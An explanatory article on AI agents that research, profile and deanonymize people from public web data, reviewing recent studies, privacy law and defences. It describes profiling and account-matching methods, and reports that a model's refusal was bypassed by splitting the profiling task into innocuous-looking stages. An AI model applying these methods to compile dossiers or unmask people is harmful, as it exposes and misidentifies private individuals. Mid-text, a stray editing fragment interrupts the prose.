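# AI agents that research and rank named people from public web data

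## What these agents do and why scattered public facts once protected people

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as web search. Some agents are used to research people. A user types in a name, and the agent searches the open web for minutes or hours, then returns a dossier, which is a report that joins facts and inferences about one person (the subject) from many sources. Some agents also score the subject or rank several subjects against each other. Reporters, detectives and intelligence services did similar work long before language models existed. They call it open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning investigation that uses only sources anyone may consult or buy. Agents do it for less money. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that profiles a person for under three dollars, and *Social-HUMINT*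 (2026) reports a cost of about sixteen cents for profiles drawn from social media.

Most people who want such a report have ordinary reasons. Journalists check the pasts of officials and of their own informants. Employers and landlords run background checks, families look for missing relatives, and headhunting firms screen many candidates. Sales teams study their buyers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Y Combinator "Customer Surveillance" Startup*, describes Outlit, a young company whose agents combine a client's call logs and sales records with customers' social media posts and their employers' websites, then recommend how to approach each customer. But the same tools can help a fraudster write a convincing fake message. They can also help with doxxing, which means publishing or passing on a person's identity, address or other private details without consent, typically exposing them to harassment.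 According to *Social-HUMINT*, attack and defence differ only in intent and authorization, since an organization can profile itself to learn what an attacker would find.

### From a name to a dossier

Laura Brandt is fictional, but the public information about her is typical. She is 43 and teaches chemistry at a secondary school in a town of 60,000 people. The school's website shows her photograph, and a running club posts her race times. The town's planning register includes her application for a loft conversion, which gives her address. Two years ago she raised money for a hospital's kidney ward on a public fundraising page. In 2009 the local paper printed a few lines about a court order against her for unpaid rent, which she paid that summer. She has never hidden any of this, but nobody she knows has seen all of it. Now a school elsewhere needs a deputy head, and a recruiter gives an AI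 agent the names of five candidates, including Laura.

The agent starts from the name and, usually, one further detail. The system that Chen and colleagues built starts from a full name and an affiliation, which a stranger can easily find on a site such as Google Scholar. Even at this stage, the wording of the request can skew the result. If a recruiter asks for "red flags", the agent searches for negative information, and a few lines in an old newspaper may then outweigh twenty years of teaching that left almost no record online.

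Next the agent searches repeatedly. It writes a query, opens the resulting pages and uses what it finds to write the next query, so the school leads to the town, and the town leads to the running club and the planning register. An ordinary search engine returns a list of links and leaves the user to read the pages. An agent also processes parts of a page that few visitors look at. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a case where ChatGPT's deep research feature found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment inside a page's HTML code. Websites often ask for this kind of detail when a customer has forgotten a password. Search typically misses information that is harder to find than Laura's race times, such as what her pupils think of her.

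text's absence of one, so none is needed.
- The facts about both legal cases, and their attribution, are unchanged.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Every later step depends on identity resolution, which means deciding whether two records or accounts belong to the same person. A second Laura Brandt lives forty kilometres away, and her travel agency went bankrupt and left customers without refunds. The agent can compare ages, towns, employers and photographs, but if it finds too few of these or gives the shared name too much weight, it may attribute the bankruptcy to the chemistry teacher. It can also make the opposite error and split one person into two, for instance when a subject has changed her surname. Mistaken identity in computer records predates language models. In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that the FBI's criminal files sometimes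 contained information about other people with similar names. A recent case involved companies rather than individuals. Moody (2026) reports that a Munich court issued an injunction against Google because its AI Overview, the machine-written answer above the search results, had confused two publishers with other, dubious firms and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

The agent extracts facts, such as a job, a date, an address or a court order, from each page it has assigned to Laura. These short facts lose their context. "Court order for unpaid rent, 2009" is accurate but omits that she paid within weeks. The agent can likewise record an accusation as a finding, or a former job as a current one.

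A language model can also infer facts that no page states. Chen and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research, in which a blogger complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work and about the price of a "34d", and remembers coming home from school to watch *Twin Peaks*. A model can work out from the traffic rule, the bra size and the television series that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 in Melbourne. Laura's race results stop for fourteen months, the fundraising page includes a thank-you to the kidney ward, and a school newsletter mentions her return in September. The agent may conclude that she has had a transplant. That may be true, but she may instead have given a kidney to her brother or taken leave to nurse him. The recruiter shouldn't know any of this, and will probably treat the agent's conclusion as fact.

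A careful agent then checks its material. Chen and colleagues list conflicting and redundant evidence among the main problems their system had to handle. Redundancy is perhaps the more misleading, because three websites that copied one newspaper item look like three confirmations. Checking also does little to catch an earlier mistake about identity, because two pages about the travel agent will agree with each other. Chen and colleagues measured an overall accuracy above 90 percent, which is high, but a dossier of a hundred facts could still contain several false ones, and the reader cannot tell which they are.

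When the agent writes the dossier, it tends to understate uncertainty. It may leave out a "possibly" that was in its working notes, and the model may add a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Source links under each paragraph help only readers who open them.

The agent then scores the five candidates for the recruiter. The scores hide any earlier mistakes, since the recruiter can't tell from a 71 whether a stranger's bankruptcy went into it. The comparison can be unfair even if every fact is right, because the scores partly reflect how much each candidate happens to have online. One of Laura's rivals gives conference talks and writes a blog about school leadership, while Laura's online record consists of race times and an old debt.

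### Practical obscurity and the mosaic effect

All the facts about Laura were public before agents existed, but that did her little harm because a stranger would have needed days to collect them and had no reason to bother. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) argues that online privacy has always rested on the time and expense of such searches. The paper's agent matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the price. American lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when public facts about them are too scattered or too expensive to collect.

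The phrase has legal weight because of the Supreme Court's 1989 decision against the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which dates the suit to 1979. The committee and a CBS news correspondent had asked the FBI for the rap sheets (histories of arrests and convictions) of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania commission had linked the family's company to organized crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. The FBI released three of the files after the men had died but refused to release anything on the fourth, Charles Medico. The journalists argued that the events in a rap sheet were already public, so he had almost no privacy interest in the compilation.

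No justice accepted that argument. The U.S. Supreme Court saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. It reasoned that the government would not have spent money compiling and indexing these facts if they were already freely available. It also observed that computers preserve what people would otherwise have forgotten. The decision is narrower than this language suggests. It interprets an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the statute on what federal agencies must release, and the Court expressly separated that question from whether someone could sue over an invasion of privacy. The decision does not stop courthouse searches by newspapers or by data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details about people who are not their customers. But it did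 limit what the press could get from the government, because the majority shielded the rap sheets of private citizens as a class, without weighing each request. Justice Harry Blackmun disagreed with that blanket rule. Vile (2009) recounts in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* that Blackmun thought disclosure might be right for, say, a congressional candidate convicted of tax fraud.

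The Court also wrote that a compilation can affect privacy more than the sum of its parts. Researchers call this the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless facts reveal something when someone combines them. Chen and colleagues sort privacy risks into facts that a page states outright, facts that a model infers from a single text, and patterns that exist in no single source. In their example of the last kind, a student posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, masks the identifying details, and adds that this is their first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the student's city, which has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so a search for first authors from that university yields the student's name despite the masking.

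Few papers on AI and privacy address this kind of risk. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 of them from 2016 to 2025 and found that less than 8 percent covered inference, aggregation or leaks through agents. American courts have applied the idea of aggregation to the police, under the name mosaic theory. Paleka and colleagues note that the courts treat long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though any passer-by could have observed each movement.

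### A name typed into a search engine

Search engines had already eroded much of this protection by the time the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up the question. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of forced property sales over social security debts, one of which concerned Mario Costeja González. The notices later appeared online. In 2009, according to inimoigustegiid.ee's summary of the case, he asked the paper to take them down because the matter had ended years before. The paper refused, saying it had published them lawfully, and he turned to Google.

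In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union classed Google's search engine as a controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used and so carries the legal duties. The court rejected Google's defence that it indexed everything on the internet without picking out personal data, and its claim that complaints belonged with the publisher. It reasoned that anyone who searches for a name gets a structured overview of that person, built from details that otherwise "could not have been interconnected or could have been only with great difficulty". A link in those results can therefore intrude on someone's privacy more than the original page does. On request, a search engine may have to remove the link from the results for the person's name, even if the information is true, was published lawfully and remains on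 the original page. Accurate data can also become irrelevant or excessive over time. However, the public's interest in the information can prevail, particularly when the person plays a role in public life.

Laura's rent order closely resembles that case, and she might well succeed against a search engine. But the remedy only removes a link from the results of a search for her name. The article stays in the newspaper's own archive, so an agent that searches there would still find it.

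The court applied a 1995 directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced it, and the United Kingdom keeps its own version of the GDPR. Like the directive, both versions cover personal data that are already public, and anyone who gathers such data in bulk needs a legal basis for doing so.

### Why a public fact can still deserve protection

Practical obscurity protected people by accident, because gathering scattered facts took so much work. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) offers a reason to value that protection even when the facts were never hidden. People share information in a particular setting, which has norms about who may pass on what, and a flow of information that breaks those norms violates privacy. A flow is described by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and transmission principle, meaning the terms on which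 the information passes. On the fundraising page, Laura told friends and donors about a kidney ward to collect money for it. The agent changes the recipient and the transmission principle by passing the same information about the same subject to an employer for a hiring decision.

Contextual integrity does not rule out all research on people. *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2010) argues that people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows appropriately. A recruiter who confirms that Laura holds the degree she lists is doing what everyone in hiring expects. Harder cases depend on what the norms are, and norms change. If every recruiter runs an agent before an interview, candidates will come to expect it, and the practice would then be acceptable under any theory that took its norms simply from current practice. Nissenbaum (2007) offers contextual integrity as a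 framework for evaluating flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy, and that limited claim seems right.

Some evidence suggests that people judge this way. Chen and colleagues analysed the 2,159 comments on a social media case in which AI search tools had gathered public information about students. Many commenters felt violated and helpless, although the names and schools were already public. People who comment on a widely shared complaint are not a representative sample, so the finding shows that the reaction exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

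### Exposure, falsehood and unfair comparison

The recruiter's file can harm Laura in three ways. It can expose true facts, such as her address, her brother's illness or the 2009 debt. It can also spread false claims, such as the bankruptcy, or compare her unfairly with the other four candidates. These harms need different remedies. Exposure can harm her even when the facts are correct, so she needs them deleted or never collected. False claims need to be corrected. An unfair ranking may contain no private or false information, and Laura could not detect it from her own file because she would need to know how the agent treated the other candidates.

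Better agents will not reduce all three harms. An agent that is better at matching records to the right person will stop confusing the teacher with the travel agent, but it will also find the teacher's home address more often.

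## The 2026 dossier experiment on consenting volunteers

Paleka and colleagues asked volunteers to let an AI agent investigate them and then judge the dossier it wrote. People can usually spot false claims about themselves that a recruiter reading the dossier would miss. The researchers also paid private investigators to research seven of the volunteers, to compare prices. The four researchers work at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR, an AI evaluation organization, and released their paper on 1 December 2026.

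Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the paper, writes that the agent started from a name and enough further detail to distinguish the subject from other people with the same name. It could read social networks, public registers, websites and photographs, and query commercial databases, including services that search past data leaks. It had no access to closed government or company systems. Using the leak services stretches the idea of public information, since people whose phone numbers were exposed in a breach never published them.

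Besides searching the web, the agent tried possible subdomains (separate sections of a website, which may have no links leading to them) and inferred time zones from the timestamps on code changes, according to Paleka and colleagues. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) that the volunteers gave informed consent after an ethics review, and that the researchers did not release the agent's implementation because of the risk of misuse.

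### Seven volunteers and three investigators

To compare the agent with professionals, the researchers fixed 88 questions in advance about seven volunteers, covering family ties, romantic relationships, where each person lived and other biographical details. Three experienced private investigators and the agent then looked for the answers. Antipov notes that the investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

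The investigators spent about four hours on each subject, at an average cost of $284, and answered 55 percent of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16. The claim that the agent is eighteen times cheaper compares these two costs, so it holds only at that score. When the agent continued to an average of $70 per subject, still about a quarter of the investigators' cost, it answered 78 percent correctly.

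The agent's later correct answers cost far more than its early ones. Volunteers had an average of between twelve and thirteen questions each, so 55 percent is about seven right answers and 78 percent is about ten. The first seven cost a little over two dollars each, and the next three cost nearly nineteen dollars each. The investigators' answers cost about forty-one dollars each. According to Antipov, the agent found an answer to 15 questions that none of the investigators found.

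This is good evidence that an agent can do a particular kind of desk research cheaply. It is weaker evidence about private investigators in general, because three investigators are a small sample of a trade in which skill presumably varies a great deal. Even if the 88 questions were independent, chance alone could move each score nine or ten percentage points either way. Questions about the same person are not independent, since a volunteer with no social media accounts, for example, makes a dozen answers hard to find at once. The gap between 55 and 78 percent is probably too wide for chance to explain, but its exact size means little.

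The rules also suited the agent. The investigators worked entirely online, whereas in an ordinary case they could telephone a former neighbour, visit an address or consult paper records. They also stopped after about four hours, and nobody knows how they would have scored with another ten. The agent was scored at two different budgets. Its score of 78 percent does not show whether it answered the remaining questions wrongly or reported finding nothing. Naming the wrong partner, for example, may do much more damage than reporting no result.

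### What the volunteers read about themselves

In the larger part of the experiment, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. They rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do comparable work. Antipov adds that 12 percent doubted whether a specialist could compile so much. The volunteers had presumably never worked as investigators, and a professional who knows which register to try first might be quicker than they estimated.

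The agent found several things that the volunteers had not thought were online. One dossier gave overlapping dates for two relationships, and the volunteer confirmed an infidelity that they had thought "well hidden". Another volunteer had never published a home address, but the family's e-mail domain encoded the street and house number. The agent linked a third volunteer to her father, a colonel, although neither had ever written publicly that they were related. A fourth dossier described how a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home years before, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. Antipov also mentions a relative in a psychiatric institution. The volunteers had consented for themselves, but a dossier on one person inevitably describes others, and their former partners, fathers and other relatives had not consented.

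The two press accounts differ on one of the main results. 爱范儿 writes that 80 percent of the participants were shocked by at least one finding, while Antipov writes that about 80 percent came across at least one fact they thought extremely hard to find. Antipov's claim is more modest, since a fact can be hard to find without being shocking. Both give a median of 11 surprising findings per participant. About 27 percent, some two dozen people, thought the information could do serious harm, which 爱范儿 specifies as harm to themselves or to people around them.

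These shares depend on who volunteered. People with a secret have a strong reason not to sign up, so 27 percent may understate how many people in the general population have something to fear. Another bias probably inflates the shares. The clues the agent used included code changes, private web domains and, in one case, the acknowledgements of an academic paper, so at least some volunteers had a technical or academic record that Laura Brandt lacks. An agent would find less on her for the same money. About fifty people who had a dossier did not complete the questionnaire. They may have been bored or upset, and in either case their answers would have changed the averages.

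### Accurate dossiers with errors in almost all of them

Almost 97 percent of the participants found at least one error, even though the dossiers had an accuracy rating of 8.2 out of 10. This is mostly because the dossiers were long, so even a small share of false statements meant at least one error in most of them. Antipov reports a closer check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers, in which about 95 percent of the statements were true, 3 percent were false and 2 percent could not be settled.

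If each statement has a 3 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, a dossier with *n* statements has a 0.97ⁿ probability of containing no errors. That probability is 74 percent for 10 statements, 22 percent for 50, and 3 percent for 115, which is about the share of participants who found nothing wrong. A 12,800-word dossier contains 115 statements if it makes one every 111 words, but most writing about a person's life is much denser. At one statement every 40 words, it would contain 320 statements, about ten of them false.

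Errors are not independent. In one dossier, the agent mistook the Facebook page of a family's cat for the profile of the volunteer's sister. Anything it then inferred about the sister from that page would also have been wrong. When false statements cluster like this, the same overall error rate leaves more dossiers without any errors, which may be why a few participants reported none even though the dossiers were so long. Those participants may also have missed some errors.

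The error about the cat could hardly have harmed the volunteer, but another dossier wrongly accused a participant of inflating their achievements. The participant said that such an accusation could end a career, and if someone published it, a court might have to treat it as defamation. 爱范儿 reports that 13 percent of the false statements assessed could have done significant harm. With an error rate of 3 percent, that would mean about one such falsehood in every 250 statements, or roughly one in a dossier of 320 statements. This estimate is rough because the number of statements per dossier is a guess and the two percentages may come from different sets of dossiers. Even at a third of that rate, a client who ordered dossiers on five job candidates would probably receive at least one damaging falsehood.

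### What 100,000 dossiers would cost

Paleka and colleagues worry less about a single dossier than about the possibility of producing very many. Antipov puts the investigators' average rate at $72 an hour, so one can estimate what the same work would cost for everyone in a small city.

| Work | Agent, per subject | Investigator, per subject | Agent, 100,000 subjects | Investigators, 100,000 subjects |
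|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 percent of the questions | $16 | $284 | $1.6 million | $28.4 million |
| 78 percent of the questions | $70 | no comparable result | $7 million | no comparable result |
| Full dossier | $100 | $2,160 (30 hours at $72) | $10 million | $216 million |

The last line is the least certain because it relies on the volunteers' guess of 30 hours. It also leaves out the difficulty of finding staff, which may have been the greater obstacle in the past. Three million hours would occupy 1,500 investigators full-time for a year. A government or a large company could perhaps have paid them, but it would also have had to recruit them, train them and trust them all to keep quiet. Using an agent requires only a budget and enough computing capacity.

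The $10 million price for 100,000 dossiers does not include checking them for errors. A practised reader needs about an hour for 12,800 words, so reading alone would add around $7 million at the investigators' rate, and opening the sources to check each claim would cost several times more. A client who must be right about every subject, such as a newspaper that plans to publish, saves much less than the table implies. Clients who can tolerate errors keep nearly all of the saving. They include advertisers, fraudsters, and authorities that want a list of suspects and are not much concerned about people listed by mistake. At the rough estimate above of one dangerous falsehood per dossier, such a client would hold about 100,000 of them.

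### An earlier agent at three dollars a person

At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Kim and colleagues presented tests in which language models with web access gathered personal details, such as e-mail addresses, for use in phishing and impersonation. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues went further and tried to reconstruct whole profiles. Their agent, IcebergExplorer, is named after three tiers of exposure, with stated facts at the top, inferences below them and the mosaic at the bottom.

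The tiers are meant to match how intrusive people find each kind of discovery, and Chen and colleagues tested this with 60 participants. Severity ratings rose from tier to tier, as expected. But when asked whether investigating public information violates privacy at all, participants gave answers ranging from no invasion to a severe one. People seem to agree that the compiled profile is disturbing but disagree about whether it was wrong to collect the information in it.

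IcebergExplorer searches in rounds. Before opening a page, the model scores its short preview in the search results for relevance, novelty and how likely the page is to lead to more information. It reads only the promising pages in full. The agent keeps a running list of facts about the subject, and each new piece of evidence can add, update or delete a fact. Without deletion, the agent would carry an early mistake about identity through to the end. After each round, the model reviews the list for gaps and for conclusions that no single page supports, then starts the next round from there.

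Chen and colleagues first ran the agent on 30 consenting scholars, all first authors at a recent computer science conference, and had people check every fact. Human experts researched the same scholars for comparison.

| Researcher | Facts per subject | Facts correct | Time per subject | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
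| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | none recorded |

The paper's summary combines results from different runs when it reports over 90 percent accuracy within ten minutes for under three dollars. The price comes from the run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. The run with GPT-4o was quick and accurate, but the model refused to work on nearly a third of the subjects. GPT-4.1, the most productive model, got a fifth of its facts wrong.

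The comparison with the experts is also less one-sided than it looks from the number of facts alone. With Gemini, the agent returned about 89 true facts and 7 false ones per scholar, while an expert returned 15 true facts and no false ones. A fraudster would prefer the agent's longer list, but a reporter on deadline, with little time to check for errors, might well prefer the expert's.

A second group of 30 volunteers, more varied in occupation and age, checked their own results. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, took about six minutes per person and found 68 facts on average. The volunteers confirmed 92 percent of these facts, which is odd because the same model reached only 79 percent with the scholars, who should have been easier to research. The two groups had different judges, and perhaps volunteers accept loosely worded statements about themselves that a careful checker would reject. The share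 of source pages that matched the right person also fell from almost 100 percent to 70 percent. It is hard to see how the facts could get better while the pages got so much worse, so the 92 percent deserves some caution.

One case from this group resembles the surprises in the December experiment. A participant had often posted about cafes and restaurants, with locations and dates. From the pattern, the agent correctly inferred the participant's weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and the participant's approximate wealth, none of which appeared in any single post.

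Chen and colleagues also tested whether such profiles make messages more persuasive. For each participant they generated job suggestions, product suggestions and post titles, half of them using IcebergExplorer's findings and half using less information or the results of simpler tools. Participants picked the most attractive ones without knowing which information had been used for each. Between 70 and 97 percent of their choices were based on the agent's findings, depending on the task and the comparison. Headhunters, advertisers and fraudsters would find this useful.

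### Two meanings of accuracy

Readers may be tempted to set the 93 percent of Chen and colleagues beside the 78 percent or the 8.2 out of 10 of Paleka and colleagues and conclude that the cheaper agent is better. The numbers answer different questions. Let *G* be the set of all true facts about a subject that someone could discover from the available sources, and let *K* be the set of facts that the agent reports. Two fractions then describe how well it has done:

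- precision = |K ∩ G| / |K|, the share of reported facts that are true
- recall = |K ∩ G| / |G|, the share of discoverable facts that the agent reports

The 93 percent measures precision, as does the close check of 20 dossiers, which found about 95 percent of the statements true. The 78 percent is closer to recall, with the 88 prepared questions used in place of *G*, which nobody can list in full. An agent that reports only a subject's name and employer will have almost perfect precision and almost no recall. The human experts, who reported 15 facts without error, were some way towards that extreme. The 8.2 rating records a subject's overall impression rather than precision or recall, and probably reflects how serious the errors were as well as how many there were.

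Chen and colleagues formally define their agent's goal as making |K ∩ G| as large as possible, which rewards every true fact but doesn't penalize false ones. They say a perfect system would report only facts in *G*, and the deletion step helps with this, but an agent that followed the formula alone would have no reason to withhold a doubtful claim.

Even the two precision figures are only roughly comparable. Chen and colleagues split their results into single facts, such as the city where someone lives, and removed duplicates. A long dossier in prose may state the same true employer several times, which would raise its score. The subjects also differed. The scholars in the first test had publications and affiliations that anyone can confirm, whereas a volunteer may be unable to answer a question about a grandparent, which is presumably why some statements could not be settled. The two papers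 also used different agents. The figures therefore support only a rough estimate that both agents, when they worked well, were wrong about one statement in ten to thirty.

### Why deletion, decoys and hidden instructions achieve little

Chen and colleagues trace the exposure to six root causes, none of which lies in the language model. Public information persists because archives and mirrors keep copies of what the owner has deleted. It can be linked across contexts because people connect their accounts with hyperlinks or reuse the same nickname. It is also more machine-readable than most people expect, since platforms extract text from photographs and files carry hidden details about their origin. Of 49 PDFs that one version of the agent collected, 15 exposed their author and the software that made them, and 7 of 49 images still contained data such as the camera model, creator or location.

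The remaining causes concern what someone can do with the material. A rare username or an unusual combination of job and town identifies one person, so the searcher no longer has to rule out namesakes. Someone can infer beliefs that a person never stated from their likes, follows and similar activity. Harmless details can also reveal something sensitive when combined, as the restaurant posts did. Together, these causes explain why individuals have so little control. The running club publishes Laura's race times and the school publishes her photograph, and neither has much reason to stop. All the volunteers in the second group told Chen and colleagues that the information was out of their control, and three quarters of them found something that others had published without their consent.

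Chen and colleagues also tested defences. One, intended for model vendors, was a standing instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks, which they tested on four models at four stages of the agent's work. It failed almost completely. The one exception was GPT-4o, which refused 7 percent of the time at the stage where the agent draws conclusions. The instruction probably failed because each stage looks like ordinary office work. A request to extract dates from a web page or merge two lists of facts does not reveal that someone is compiling a profile.

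For individuals, they tested two kinds of trap on a personal web page: text telling any visiting model to ignore its task, and a set of invented facts. Alone or combined, the traps worked in at most 0.23 percent of attempts. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Later models may behave differently, though developers have good reason to make them more resistant to stray instructions on web pages, which attackers also commonly use.

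Paleka and colleagues tried subtler decoys on one volunteer. According to 爱范儿, these were small, reversible falsehoods that other people would not notice. A paper's acknowledgements thanked a girlfriend who did not exist, a social media profile gave a false birth year and home town, and the dates of an internship on LinkedIn were shifted slightly. The agent was not fooled, and it noted in the dossier that the subject was deliberately obscuring some details. Only the fake girlfriend had any effect. The agent spent an extra 5 percent of its budget checking whether she was real, which would be about five dollars at the usual price of a dossier.

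One volunteer is too few to show whether decoys work, and a person who planted false details consistently from the start might do better. But the result fits the list of root causes. Someone who alters a birth year in one profile leaves the true year, or clues to it, in several other places, and an agent that compares sources will notice the conflict. Decoys can also hurt the person who uses them, because an employer who reads that a candidate has been obscuring details may doubt the candidate's honesty, and the candidate will have no chance to explain that the decoys were meant for a machine.

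Removal at the source has worked better, at least in a few cases. Chen and colleagues used the agent's reports to help volunteers file erasure requests with the original publishers and platforms, and they report that both the content and its copies were taken down. The agent helped the volunteers here, since they could not have requested the deletion of pages they didn't know existed. Chen and colleagues also recommend that publishers remove hidden data from files, avoid linking accounts automatically, and print initials instead of full names in award announcements. They did not measure how much these steps would help, and a newspaper or a university would lose something by printing only initials.

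In the December experiment, 42 percent of the participants thought that AI assistants should generally refuse to profile people, 14 percent thought that they should generally help, and 44 percent took neither position. The participants had volunteered for a dossier and had just read it, so they knew unusually well what they were judging, but reading it may also have alarmed them. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to make intrusive research on ordinary people a priority for misuse prevention and to test for it before releasing a model, as they already do for cyberattacks.

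Refusal can work when a company sees the whole request. Chen and colleagues gave the names of the 30 scholars to Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research feature, and it refused every time. When IcebergExplorer gave the same model the job in small pieces, the model refused for only one of the 30 scholars.

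## Putting names to anonymous accounts

The dossier experiments started from a known name, but an agent can also start from an anonymous account and look for the person behind it, which researchers call deanonymization. Many people post under a pseudonym, a lasting username that hides who they are, so that they can write about an illness, an employer or a government without people at work connecting the posts to them. Practical obscurity protected most of them, because identifying someone meant reading years of posts for clues.

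*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested how much of that work language models can take over. Two of its authors, Simon Lermen and Daniel Paleka, later worked on the December dossier experiment.

### Hacker News users and interviewed scientists

Researchers can score such a test only if they know who owns the anonymous accounts, so Lermen and colleagues started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts, removing the user's name, usernames, personal websites and anything else that a single search would trace to the user. It kept employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. An agent then used the summary to search the open web for the user.

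The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest, so its precision was 90 percent. Each profile cost between one and four dollars. The agent did worse on Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, where it named 13 of 25 academics correctly and 5 wrongly. It named few of the 36 people who had asked for advice on software careers (9 correctly and 1 wrongly), probably because they seldom mentioned an employer or a project.

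The news site CyberScoop points out that none of these people had been hiding and that, for ethical reasons, the researchers did not test their methods on real anonymous posters. That is true of the Hacker News and Reddit tests, but another group had been promised some anonymity. The AI company Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask 1,250 professionals how they use AI at work, and had published the transcripts with some details removed. The computer scientist Tianshi Li had already identified 6 of 24 scientists among them by matching the projects they described to published papers.

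Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on transcripts of 33 scientists talking about their past research. The agent named 11 of them. The researchers judged 9 of the names right and rejected the other 2, which contradicted something in the transcripts. They say the 9 are their best judgement, because they had no list of true identities to check against.

### Searching a database of candidates

An open-web agent is hard to study because nobody outside the search company can tell how much the search engine contributes. The researchers therefore built a second attack that searches a fixed database for a match. This could represent a stalker who knows a victim's name and wants to find their secret account among thousands, or a government that wants to connect a dissident's old account to a new one. Both are examples of identity resolution without a shared name.

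The attack begins with a language model reading everything an account has posted and writing a short list of lasting traits, such as a town, an occupation, a hobby or a political conviction. Software then converts each list into a long row of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For example, "keeps ball pythons" ends up close to "reptile owner" although they share no words. Comparing numbers takes little computation, so a computer can reduce tens of thousands of candidates to a shortlist of 15 or 100. Finally, a language model reads the shortlist and reasons about which candidate, if any, is the same person.

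Reasoning matters because similarity alone often ranks the wrong account first. In one test, the right account ranked first by similarity only about 60 percent of the time, but it was in the top 15 about 80 percent of the time. The attack also rates its confidence in each match and withholds any name rated below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall.

Lermen and colleagues compared this with the method Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to match supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. That method counts the items two profiles share and gives rare items more weight. It works on tables of ratings but not on ordinary prose.

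The researchers built three datasets with known answers. The first matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, again after removing direct identifiers. For the second, they took Reddit users with at least three years of activity, split each history into halves separated by a one-year gap, and tested whether the attack could rejoin the halves. For the third, they took people who discussed films in both Reddit's main film forum and smaller specialist ones, and used only their opinions of films.

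| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 55% | 45% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, smaller database | 1,000 | 68% | not reported |
| Reddit histories cut in two | 10,000 | 67% | 38% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The paper's summary reports up to 68 percent recall at 90 percent precision, against nearly zero for the best older method, which reached 0.1 percent on Hacker News and 0.4 percent on the divided histories. The 68 percent is the top of a wide range. It matches the test with only 1,000 candidates, and recall fell by about nine percentage points each time the database grew tenfold. Extrapolating to a million candidates gives 45 percent, though no one has run the attack on a database of that size. The 45 percent recall reported at 99 percent precision is also uncertain, because the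 paper elsewhere gives 33 percent for the same database.

In the film test, the attack found a larger share of the users who had mentioned more films in both places. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both, and the attack found 3 percent of them. It found 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### How many people get the wrong name

Suppose someone runs the attack on 1,000 anonymous accounts whose owners all have profiles in the database. At 68 percent recall, 680 accounts get the right name. At 90 percent precision, these 680 are nine tenths of all the names given, so the attack gives about 756 names, of which about 76 are wrong. The other 244 or so accounts get no name.

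Outside a laboratory, many of the owners will not be in the database at all. An employer might compare 1,000 accounts on a teachers' forum with its own staff list, when only ten members of staff have ever posted there. Any name that the attack gives to the other 990 is wrong by definition. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this situation, which in slightly simpler notation is

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

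Here *π* is the share of accounts whose owner is in the database, *R* is recall, and *W* is the share of those accounts that get a wrong name. *F* is the share of accounts without a match that get any name. In the example, *R* is 0.68 and *W* is 0.076. The paper doesn't report *F*, so the table below uses the value of *W* for it. This probably makes the attack look more accurate than it is. If the owners were removed from the database, the accounts that had got a wrong name would presumably still get one, and some accounts that had been matched correctly would now be matched to strangers too.

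| Accounts with a match, out of 1,000 | Right names | Wrong names | Share of names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 680 | 76 | 10% |
| 500 | 340 | 76 | 18% |
| 100 | 68 | 76 | 53% |
| 10 | 7 | 76 | 92% |

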